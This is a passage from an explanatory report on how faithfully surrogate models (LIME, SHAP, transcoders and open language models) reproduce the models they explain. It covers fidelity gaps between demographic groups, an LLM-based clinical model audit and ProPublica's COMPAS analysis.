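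In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80 per cent of the income range, then tested the network and its surrogate on the rest. This table gives the root mean squared errors in predicting actual prices.

| Income group | Fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
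| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matched the network about equally well in the middle and highest groups, but it predicted prices worse than the network in one group and better in the other. Fidelity therefore did not indicate which model predicted prices better.

The low score for the lowest incomes does concern how well the surrogate describes the network. Eshbaugh attributes it to strongly nonlinear behaviour in that range. The score could also be low because the network's outputs vary less there. The formula divides by their variance, so less variation would lower the score even if the gaps between surrogate and network stayed the same size. Either way, a surrogate that reproduces less than a third of the variation is a weak basis for explaining predictions about poorer households, and a reader who saw only the score for the middle group would miss the problem.

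### Fidelity near the case and further away

The housing results are one instance of the general rule that fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. Burger makes this explicit by writing the average squared gap between surrogate and model as D_μ(g, f), where μ is the distribution of test inputs. This distribution can differ from the one used to fit the surrogate. If we divide the inputs into separate regions A₁ to A_K, the overall disagreement is an average of the regional figures, weighted by how many inputs fall in each region:

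D_μ(g, f) = Σ μ(A_k) · D_{μ|A_k}(g, f)

A surrogate can therefore score well overall but do badly in a small region, even one containing the case it is supposed to explain. The regional figures from Burger's experiment show how this happens near the decision boundary of a neural network that separated two interlocking crescents of points. For each case he wanted to explain, Burger fitted a logistic formula to 3,000 random inputs and tested it on 4,500 others.

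| Distance from the explained case | Share of test inputs | Average squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 |

Most of the random inputs landed far from the explained points, so the overall figure mostly describes distant inputs. At the explained points, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. The network's probability there was about 0.5, so a typical surrogate would have given about 0.3 or 0.7.

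Burger also compared the surrogates with a constant baseline, r, which gives every input the same average probability. His skill score is 1 − D(g, f)/D(r, f), which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate no better than the baseline. The surrogates scored 0.74 over all the inputs but only 0.26 close to the explained cases. The exact numbers depend on this example, which has two features and uses only points near the boundary. But the weighting formula applies to every model, so a local surrogate needs a separate score for the area around its case.

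### Impossible inputs

Local surrogates learn from altered copies of a case, and some of these copies may be impossible. Burger measured how often this happens using the Adult dataset, a set of American census records that researchers often use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. He altered five numerical features (age, education, weekly working hours, capital gains and capital losses) in the records of 250 people. When he added independent Gaussian noise to each feature, 72.9 per cent of the copies broke a physical constraint. When he used noise that preserved the correlations between features, the rate was no better, at 73.2 per cent.

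Nearly all the violations were negative capital gains or losses. If a person has zero for both, symmetric noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three-quarters of the copies. Preserving correlations does not help, because a Gaussian distribution has no lower limit.

These percentages do not apply to LIME in general. When Burger ran LIME's sampler on six Adult features that did not include capital gains or losses, only 0.2 per cent of the copies were impossible. But a detector that flagged 10 per cent of real records as unusual flagged 36 per cent of LIME's copies. Unusual inputs can be informative, as the high earners in zip B were for the redlining lender, but a surrogate fitted mostly to them may not describe how the model treats real people.

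### Similar fidelity, different weights

Burger's last experiment shows on real data that surrogates with nearly equal fidelity can give different reasons. He trained a random forest on six features of the Adult dataset. For each of 250 people, he then fitted LIME surrogates to the forest's outputs, one using real neighbouring records and others using the same records with some or all of the columns shuffled. Shuffling breaks the correlations between features but keeps each feature's values.

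The surrogates' predictions were almost equally close to the forest's on a separate set of real neighbours, with average squared differences between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Shuffling all the columns changed the feature with the largest weight in 20 per cent of cases. Drawing a new sample of unshuffled records changed it in 8 per cent, so part of the effect is due to chance. An applicant could get a different main reason depending on how the analyst prepared the data, and the analyst could not tell from the fidelity scores which reason to prefer.

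With LIME's own sampler, the top feature differed from the first surrogate's in 90 per cent of cases. Fidelity also fell, with an average squared gap of 0.017. Burger points out that the sampler differs from the others in several ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. It also doesn't show which weights are right, because nobody knows the forest's correct local weights.

Stable weights don't prove that a surrogate is good, either. In *φ-Table* (2025), linear surrogates for models of concrete strength and airfoil noise kept stable weights when the researchers resampled the data, although their fidelity was only moderate. A surrogate can consistently give a feature the wrong weight if the same correlation distorts every fit.

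*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) sets four criteria for a rule that is supposed to describe a neural network. Three are the usual comparisons of outputs or accuracy. For the fourth, the researchers intervene on the network to preserve only the components named in the rule, then check whether the rule still matches the network. A rule that matches the intact network's outputs but omits components the network needs should fail this test.

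### Fidelity gaps between demographic groups

Since fidelity varies across inputs, it can also vary across groups of people. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, by Balagopalan and colleagues, measured this on four datasets, which covered income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and re-arrest. For each dataset they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, then explained both with LIME, SHAP, a decision tree and an additive model. One of their measures is how far the worst-served group's fidelity falls below the average:

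Δ = max over groups of (average fidelity − group's fidelity)

The gaps were largest for neural networks. On the bar exam data, LIME's agreement with the network was 21.4 percentage points lower for the worst-served racial group than on average, and the additive surrogate's was 13.5 points lower. On the re-arrest data, the gap was less than 1 point for every method in the published tables.

The group with the least faithful explanations can be the majority. On the income data, LIME's fidelity to the network differed by 20.6 points between men and women, but the sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below average. That sex must therefore make up about two-thirds of the data, which in this dataset means men.

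SHAP's gap was always zero when it used all the features, because its attributions then add up to the model's output by construction. Its fidelity is therefore perfect for everyone, however it divides credit among the features, so the zero gap is little evidence that its explanations are good. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as people often do to keep an explanation short.

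Balagopalan and colleagues also proved how a surrogate's errors affect an audit for discrimination that compares how often two groups get a positive prediction. The surrogate's gap between the groups minus the model's gap equals the difference between the groups' average errors. An error is the surrogate's output minus the model's. For example, the redlining lender's income rule denies 74 per cent of minority applicants where the lender denies 80, an average error of −6 points. It denies 26 per cent of other applicants where the lender denies 20, an average error of +6 points. The difference is −12 points, so the rule understates the lender's 60-point racial gap by 12 points.

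The income rule also shows that the direction of the errors matters. It agrees with the lender on 90 per cent of applicants in each racial group, so comparing agreement rates would reveal no gap. To check whether a surrogate hides discrimination, an auditor should therefore compare the average signed error for each group. In the study, the gaps in average signed error were smaller than the gaps in agreement, reaching 3.8 points for LIME and 4.9 points for the decision tree, both on the bar exam data.

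Retraining the surrogates to do better on the cases or groups they mimicked worst helped only sometimes. Retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it first got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three datasets but not on the re-arrest data. Training the decision tree on equal numbers of examples from each group made little difference on most datasets and substantially widened the gap in one case.

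In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) simulated 20,000 people in two groups and varied one condition at a time to find what causes gaps in explanation fidelity between groups. A shortage of data from one group mattered little. When the model did not receive group membership, LIME's fidelity gap stayed at about 0.2 points whether the disadvantaged group made up 5 or 50 per cent of the training data. Leaving part of that group's range out of the training data produced larger gaps, of up to 4.5 points.

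By far the largest gaps arose when the same feature predicted the outcome differently in the two groups. The gap rose to 27.6 points for a neural network that did not receive group membership, compared with 5.9 for one that did, and stayed below 1 point for logistic regression. A linear surrogate can easily mimic a linear model, even one that fits the data poorly, so a small gap may only mean that the model is simple.

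The simulations did not predict the results on real data very well. On the Adult records, where the relation between working hours and income differs between men and women, adding sex as an input to the network slightly widened the gap, from 6.7 to 7.8 points. (The paper's text gives lower figures, but its table lists those as the gap from the average.) Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that differences in the causal structure of the data may explain the reversal. Their results support the claim that data and models can cause such gaps better than they predict the size of the gaps in any particular system.

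A surrogate that matches a model equally well for every group may still explain its decisions better for some groups than for others. For example, a lender's surrogate could match 95 per cent of decisions for each of two groups, even if its explanations were true for one group and false for the other. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that the fairness of explanations is an interventional quantity, which observational data cannot identify without causal assumptions.

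### Auditing clinical models through queries

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, November 2026) tested how much an auditor can learn by choosing the inputs. Using records of 19,435 patients from a stroke trial, Liu and Yang trained four kinds of model to predict two outcomes from 25 clinical features. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models, for a total of 32 models. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and the third had an implausible jump in risk at some value of age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

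The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write code to query a model and do calculations on the results, but could not see the model's internals, the patient records or the list of flaws. It audited each of the 32 models three times. A program then judged the reports by rules the researchers had fixed before the first run.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models, and listed it as the first problem in 68 of those 69. All three misses were on the same model, whose flaw was the smallest of the planted reversals. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is closer to 23 successes out of 24 than to 69 out of 72 independent tests. The researchers give a 95 per cent interval of 80 to 99 per cent for the success rate.

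A conventional script also found all 24 flaws, but comparing it with the language model is uneven. The people who wrote the script knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, while the language model had to supply that medical knowledge itself. However, the language model's instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, and most of the flaws were large. Most of the subgroup and step flaws changed the log-odds by 1, enough to move a predicted risk of 50 per cent to 27 or 73 per cent. The study therefore does not show how well either auditor would detect a subtle flaw of an unexpected kind.

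GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 655 (60 per cent) failed. A failed report was not necessarily invented, because most kinds of report had to identify an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds to pass, and many described smaller effects or effects on particular patients. Liu and Yang later sorted the failures by testing each claim on the model again.

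| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| In the model, but below the threshold | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

By this count, 15 per cent of the reports had no support in the tests, though some of those might hold for the exact patient the auditor had constructed. The researchers chose these categories after seeing the results, so the breakdown is weaker evidence than the planned check.

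The failures do show that the auditor was poor at selecting effects worth reporting. Nearly all the effects below the threshold were small steps in models built from decision trees, whose outputs change in steps by design. Half of these steps were 0.15 or smaller, which would move a risk of 50 per cent to at most 54 per cent. The auditor also listed 17 problems per run on average for clean models and 10 for flawed ones, so a hospital could not tell from the length of the list whether anything was seriously wrong. It could test each claim with further queries, and Liu and Yang recommend that a program do this before a person reads the report.

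The auditor also wrote a surrogate for each model. On average, these reproduced 97.6 per cent of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9 per cent for an analyst's simpler formula. They had a median of 128 terms to the analyst's 42, so few clinicians would want to read them. Letting the auditor see the weights of two neural networks barely changed fidelity, which was 95.1 per cent with the weights and 94.7 per cent without them.

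Knowing what a model computes was much less useful for learning about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight clean models, but only 11 per cent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent for random pairs of features. A standard regression scan of the patient records produced a shorter list, of which 28 per cent held. After the researchers discarded candidates that failed a check on the training data, the two methods were about equal, at 33 and 30 per cent. Flexible models learn noise along with real patterns, so an accurate description of one includes the noise.

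## Surrogates for language models

The clinical models in that audit took 25 features, so an auditor could vary each one in turn. A language model takes whole pages of text and computes with billions of numbers, and researchers often study a substitute to learn how it reached an answer. Some replace parts of the network with a copy built from pieces that people can interpret. Others, who cannot see inside the model, look inside a different one that gives similar answers. Either substitute can match the original's answers while computing them in a different way.

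### Transcoders and replacement models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by passing the text through a series of layers. Most layers have two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the residual stream, a list of numbers that later layers take as input.

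MLPs are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) introduced transcoders to address this. A transcoder is a wider network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. A penalty on activity keeps most of its hidden units at zero for any one token. The hidden units are the transcoder's learned features, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as the city of Copenhagen.

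An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder to study models made by their employer, Anthropic. Each of its learned features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If aₖ stands for the activities of the learned features in layer k, the estimate of the MLP output in layer l is

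ŷₗ = Σ W(k→l) aₖ

where the sum runs over every layer k up to and including l, and W(k→l) holds the weights through which layer k's learned features write to layer l. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first term sums the gap between the estimates and the real MLP outputs, yₗ, over the layers. The second penalizes each active learned feature i according to its activity and the overall length of its output weights, Wᵢ. The constant λ sets the size of the penalty, and c sets how quickly it levels off. Neither term measures whether the transcoder computes its outputs in the same way as the network.

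Replacing all the MLPs with the estimates gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention. For a single prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph that shows the active learned features and how much each adds to the others. For example, given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through learned features that promote the letters D, A and G.

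### How well the replacement matches

The largest transcoder for Anthropic's 18-layer research model had 10 million learned features. The replacement model built from it gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because the team kept only those that the original answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The average error in reproducing the MLP outputs was about 11.5 per cent. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, a transcoder with 30 million features had an average error of 21.7 per cent.

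Other replacement models have scored higher. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59 per cent token accuracy for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on the study's own prompts. As with tabular surrogates, these figures depend heavily on the test inputs. A replacement could also give the right next token and still lack a circuit that the original has. The memory study's high figure therefore cannot rule out a poor replacement as the reason it found no circuit of a certain kind in that model, contrary to the study's claim.

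To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the replacement's errors back in as constants and freeze the attention patterns. This "local replacement model" gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The match is guaranteed by construction, like SHAP's perfect fidelity when it uses every feature, so it is not evidence that the graph is right. The researchers themselves warn that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a fundamentally different function.

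Freezing attention can also leave the most important step behind an answer unexplained. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the "B" to a learned feature that marks text following "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that part of the computation ran through attention.

### A memorised data point

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example of a transcoder that computes the right outputs in the wrong way. The network in the example takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

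yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each number in the training data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on such data learns the same solution as the network, with one feature for the positive side of each number and one for the negative side.

Olah then repeated a single data point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), many times in the training data. With p making up 5 per cent of the data, the transcoder developed a learned feature that adds

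p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

to the output. This learned feature responds to p and writes out p, so the transcoder has memorised the point. The network has not, since it treats p like any other input.

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. At p, the product p·x is 3, ReLU returns 1, and the memorising feature outputs the correct answer, (1, 1, 1), for the first three numbers. If we lower the first input to 0.9, the network lowers only its first output, but the memorising feature lowers all three. Someone reading the transcoder would conclude that the second output depends on the first input, even though it doesn't in the network.

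The cause is much the same as in the redlining example. The first three inputs are always equal in the copies of p, so those copies cannot show which input each output depends on. The rest of the data can, but the sparsity penalty favours the memorising solution because it needs only one active learned feature at p, while the network's own solution needs three.

Olah therefore says that this kind of false memory can occur only if the transcoder's training data repeats a point and its training rewards sparse activity. When he varied both, the product of the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity reward determined whether memorising features appeared. Real language models do memorise some passages, and a transcoder feature that captured this would be faithful. But finding a memorising feature in a transcoder does not show whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder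 did.

A possible remedy is to train the transcoder to respond to small changes as the network does. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the network's table and the memorising feature's table (again with λ = 1) are quite different:

| | Network: x₁, x₂, x₃ | Memorising feature: x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
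| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Jacobian matching adds a penalty for the squared difference between the two tables. Computing the full tables would take a lot of computation for a large model, so Olah compares how the network and the transcoder respond to a small step in a random direction, which gives the same penalty on average. Training then uses the effects of small interventions as well as outputs. In the toy model this removed the memorising feature, although the learned features for the three repeated numbers stayed slightly distorted.

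A transcoder can match the model's Jacobian spuriously by learning features that have large weights but are barely active, since these change its own Jacobian with little effect on sparsity. A perfect match may also be undesirable. Researchers think that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, which is called superposition. Superposition should blur the model's Jacobian, and a transcoder that matched it exactly would reproduce the blur. Olah calls the note "very preliminary" and asks readers to place low confidence in its claims.

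### Two steps turned into one

Olah points out that ordinary transcoders have limited room to go wrong, because each must reproduce the network's state after a single step. Cross-layer transcoders have more room, since one learned feature can write to many later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows what can go wrong as a result.

The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). Each input is 1 or −1, and a XOR b is true when a and b differ. The first layer computes

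e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

Transcoders of both kinds reproduced the outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs. The ordinary ones also reproduced the two steps. The cross-layer transcoder, given enough sparsity pressure, activated no learned features in the second layer. Its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly, like a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true.

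A single step is enough for this because one ReLU can pick out one input. For example, ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, and it is 0 for the other 15 inputs. Three similar formulas cover the other true cases. The transcoder's circuit therefore goes straight from the inputs to the answer and produces e, f, g and h only as by-products. But the real network no longer computes the answer when the connection between its layers is cut.

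The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. To follow the real circuit, the transcoder would have to activate another learned feature in the second layer, which would add to the penalty. Extending an active first-layer feature to write to the second layer adds less, because the penalty uses the overall length of the feature's output weights. A feature that writes with strength 1 to two layers has a length of √2, or about 1.4, whereas two separate features have a total length of 2. For N layers, the lengths are √N and N. Measuring the length for each layer separately and adding up the results would remove this advantage, but in an informal trial on Qwen 3 models it did little to even out activity across the layers.

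The true circuits of real language models are unknown, so the evidence from these models is indirect. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active learned features in its first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in each layer. In Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from the first two layers of the cross-layer transcoder, while those from ordinary transcoders were spread fairly evenly across layers. The shortcut theory predicts both results, but some concentration in early layers would be expected even if cross-layer transcoders were faithful, because they are supposed to merge a pattern that persists through many layers into one early learned feature.

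The two kinds also led to conflicting explanations of how Gemma 2 completes the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph looked like pure memorisation. The ordinary transcoders' graph included learned features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also responded to 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and to none of 20 control texts. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" in the licence and shifted predictions towards words such as "publishing" and "printing" in a similar made-up one. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph. This is fairly good evidence that the cross-layer graph left something out, though the researchers accept that the ordinary transcoders could instead have added structure that the model doesn't have.

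Some researchers think unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. In the toy example, such inputs can be surprisingly hard to find. A table made of the four ReLU formulas agrees with the network on every input between −1 and 1, including fractions. The two do come apart further out. If a is 1.5, b is −1.5 and the others are 0, the network returns 1 and the table returns 0. (The trained transcoder is not exactly this table and might fail sooner.)

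The objection is good if people only want to know which inputs matter, because functions that agree everywhere depend on the same inputs. It is weaker if they want to know how a model works inside. A program can multiply by repeated addition or by long multiplication and give identical answers. Someone who wants to edit the model, or check whether it computes sums or has memorised them, needs to know which method it uses. In the toy network, deleting the second-layer neuron removes the answer, and nobody could predict that from the cross-layer transcoder's circuit.

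### Testing replacement models by intervention

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that explanations from a replacement model are first of all about the replacement. Researchers can test a graph by changing a learned feature and observing the effect on the original model's output, which provides some evidence about the original.

Ameisen and colleagues removed learned features one at a time on 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on other learned features and the graphs' predictions. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They note that their method almost guarantees that the graphs' direct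 links between learned features will pass such tests, so only the later, indirect effects are a real test. The graphs therefore seem better at predicting effects a few layers ahead than at describing a whole computation.

Weaker tests compare the graph with a random baseline. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) found that removing the learned features and paths traced by a cross-layer transcoder changed the output much more than removing random ones. This suggests that the traced parts matter, but a lookup table could pass the same test.

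An intervention that has no effect can also be misleading. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), removing a single learned feature from a cross-layer transcoder usually had no effect, because other features could compensate. Single edits had the same problem with the lender who denied anyone who lived in B or had a low income. If an applicant met both conditions, changing only one of them would not reverse the denial.

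Low reconstruction error does not guarantee that a surrogate will even preserve the model's outputs. The transcoders in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) needed an extra training term to work well with the layers around them. Without it, their reconstruction error stayed very low, but the model's outputs diverged more when the researchers swapped them in, especially in the final layers.

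*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) applied Olah's idea to real models by comparing Jacobians. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the real MLP's. Almost all of this similarity came from learned features that each closely copied a single neuron. The other features alone had a similarity of about 0.05, and they were less likely to reappear when the researchers trained a second transcoder from a different random start.

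Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model from only the most active neurons, with a small trained correction. It reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did but matched the original model's predictions better. Transcoders did learn some features that neurons did not show, such as features for particular two-word phrases, but it is unclear whether the model itself represents these phrases separately. Superposition should lower the Jacobian score even for a good transcoder, so a score of 0.3 does not mean that 70 per cent of the mechanism is wrong. They did not test whether the learned features behave faithfully under larger interventions.

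In one of its best-known results, Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder and an intervention to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ended the next line with "rabbit". The transcoder's features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them and injecting another word at the line break changed the ending, but doing so elsewhere did not, which suggested that the model plans its rhymes.

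Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a similar intervention on four small open models with six open cross-layer transcoders. It again worked at only one position, but this was almost always the last token before the rhyme. Intervening at the line break did not redirect the rhyme. Random learned features also tended to have their greatest effect at the last token, so a sharp peak there is poor evidence of planning. Jacopin then replaced the model's entire state at the line break, without using the transcoders, with its state from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

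This last test suggests that the small models don't plan at the line break, in which case the transcoders did not miss anything there. Jacopin describes the result as a limit on where the original finding applies, not a refutation of it. The study could also have overlooked some learned features that represent a plan, because it chose features by the words they promote, whereas Anthropic traced them from a particular completion.

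Other studies compare transcoders with mechanisms that researchers already know. Goodfire tested a cross-layer transcoder on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For this prompt, earlier work had found neurons in GPT-2 Small that promote years later than the starting year. The transcoder also had learned features that promote large numbers, but some ignored the starting year and would promote 62 even when the starting year ended in 90. Another was active only when the starting year ended in a number between 06 and 14. Goodfire suggests that the features that ignore the starting year may look odd because the analysis considers each feature in isolation.

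*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence from a model with a known structure. Its transcoder learned vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, compared with 0.465 for a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce a layer's activity rather than its computation. Learning to imitate the computation helped here, though the transcoder's vectors still differed considerably from the true ones.

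### Reading an open model to explain a closed one

Transcoders require access to the network's internals, which companies often keep private. Outside researchers may instead study an open model and hope their findings also apply to the closed one. Chlenski and colleagues, at Meta, tested this in June 2026. Unlike LIME's formulas and transcoders, which are fitted to mimic their targets, the surrogates in this study are separate language models that happen to give similar answers.

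The study compared eleven models: four Llama models from Meta, four Qwen 2.5 models from Alibaba, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. A model's answer to a question is summarised by its log-odds,

ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

which anyone can calculate if the provider reveals the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The researchers then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change in ℓ. This change, Δℓ, is the sentence's attribution, and it comes from an intervention on the model itself.

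They measured four levels of fidelity between a surrogate and its target:

- **Prediction fidelity** is the squared correlation, r², between the two models' values of ℓ.
- **Attribution fidelity** is the r² between their values of Δℓ.
- **Mechanistic fidelity** compares signals inside the models, such as attention patterns, and requires both models to be open.
- **Cross-level fidelity** measures how well the surrogate's internal signals predict the target's attributions.

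Across all pairs of models, median fidelity on BoolQ was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions. Repeating the measurement gave an attribution fidelity of at least 0.913, so random variation explains little of the shortfall. The closest pair, two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama, scored 0.956 for predictions and 0.826 for attributions. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, median attribution fidelity fell to 0.168.

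The gap between the two medians nearly disappears when the correct answer is held fixed:

| BoolQ questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True, and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| False, and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Two models that usually answer correctly will both have high log-odds when the answer is true and low log-odds when it is false. This raises the correlation between their log-odds even if their confidence on individual questions has little in common. For Llama 3.1-8B and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity was 0.66 over all questions, but 0.42 over those whose answer was true and 0.35 over those whose answer was false. An attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so this effect cancels out.

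The last two rows of the table need careful interpretation because keeping only the questions that both models get right removes much of the variation in their log-odds, which tends to lower prediction fidelity. The researchers offer this comparison only as a diagnostic. Holding the answer fixed mainly shows that 0.718 overstates how closely the models' predictions agree. Attribution fidelity stays at about 0.43, so the surrogates' explanations don't get much better.

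Attention patterns show how much a model draws on each part of the text, and people often use them to judge which parts affect its answer. Among the open models, median agreement on average attention was 0.904, but one model's attention predicted the effects of deleting sentences from another's prompt with a median r² of only 0.002. Models that attend to the same sentences can still differ in how those sentences affect their answers.

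Measurements of the models' internal responses help explain this. Deleting a sentence moved the final internal state by similar amounts in different models (median r² of 0.843), but the models agreed much less on how far that movement pointed towards "yes" or "no" (0.201). Chlenski and colleagues call the pattern an "access-validity inversion" because signals that require access to the internals agree closely across models but are poor guides to what drives the answers, while simple deletion tests need much less access and directly measure effects on the answers.

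An open surrogate can still be useful for some prompts. In one test, Qwen 2.5-14B was used to identify the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o's answer. On the third of prompts in which one sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, it was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for choosing by word overlap and 29 per cent for chance. On the other prompts, it was right only 47 per cent of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help to identify the prompts on which it was a good surrogate.

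The study covers only tasks with a few fixed answers, and deleting a sentence can leave an unnatural text. Anyone who can measure attribution fidelity can already delete sentences from the closed model's prompts, so they do not need a surrogate to find out which sentences matter. A surrogate would be most valuable for learning about the target's internal workings, but the study could not compare those directly. The open models' internal signals mostly predicted the targets' attributions poorly. The study could not run even the first two levels of the test on Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT-5 family, because neither company gives users the probabilities needed to calculate ℓ.

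## Audits of deployed scoring, lending and insurance systems

Courts, lenders and insurers also use models that outsiders cannot inspect. Some auditors have only records of past decisions, while others can submit made-up applications that differ in a single answer and compare the results. The best-known dispute, over whether COMPAS is biased against Black defendants, began with an audit based on records.

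### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

In 2016 reporters at ProPublica used a public records request to get the COMPAS scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a person as reoffending if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years.

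COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the company that makes COMPAS, Northpointe, labels 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica grouped medium and high scores together and fitted a logistic regression to 6,172 defendants:

log-odds of a medium or high score = −1.526 + 0.477 (if Black) + 1.308 (if under 25) − 1.356 (if over 45) + 0.269 × (number of prior offences) + …

The remaining terms cover sex, other racial groups, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. The regression is a surrogate in that it predicts COMPAS's outputs, although ProPublica used it to test for bias, not to replace the score.

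ProPublica concluded from the weight of 0.477 that Black defendants were 45 per cent more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score. That percentage applies to one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences who faces a felony charge and does not reoffend. The formula gives him a 17.9 per cent chance of a higher score if he is white and 25.9 per cent if he is Black. If he has five prior offences, the chances are 45 and 57 per cent, so the Black defendant is 26 per cent more likely to get one.

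ProPublica also compared the scores with what happened afterwards, using a slightly larger group of 7,214 people.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Scored low, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those who scored medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

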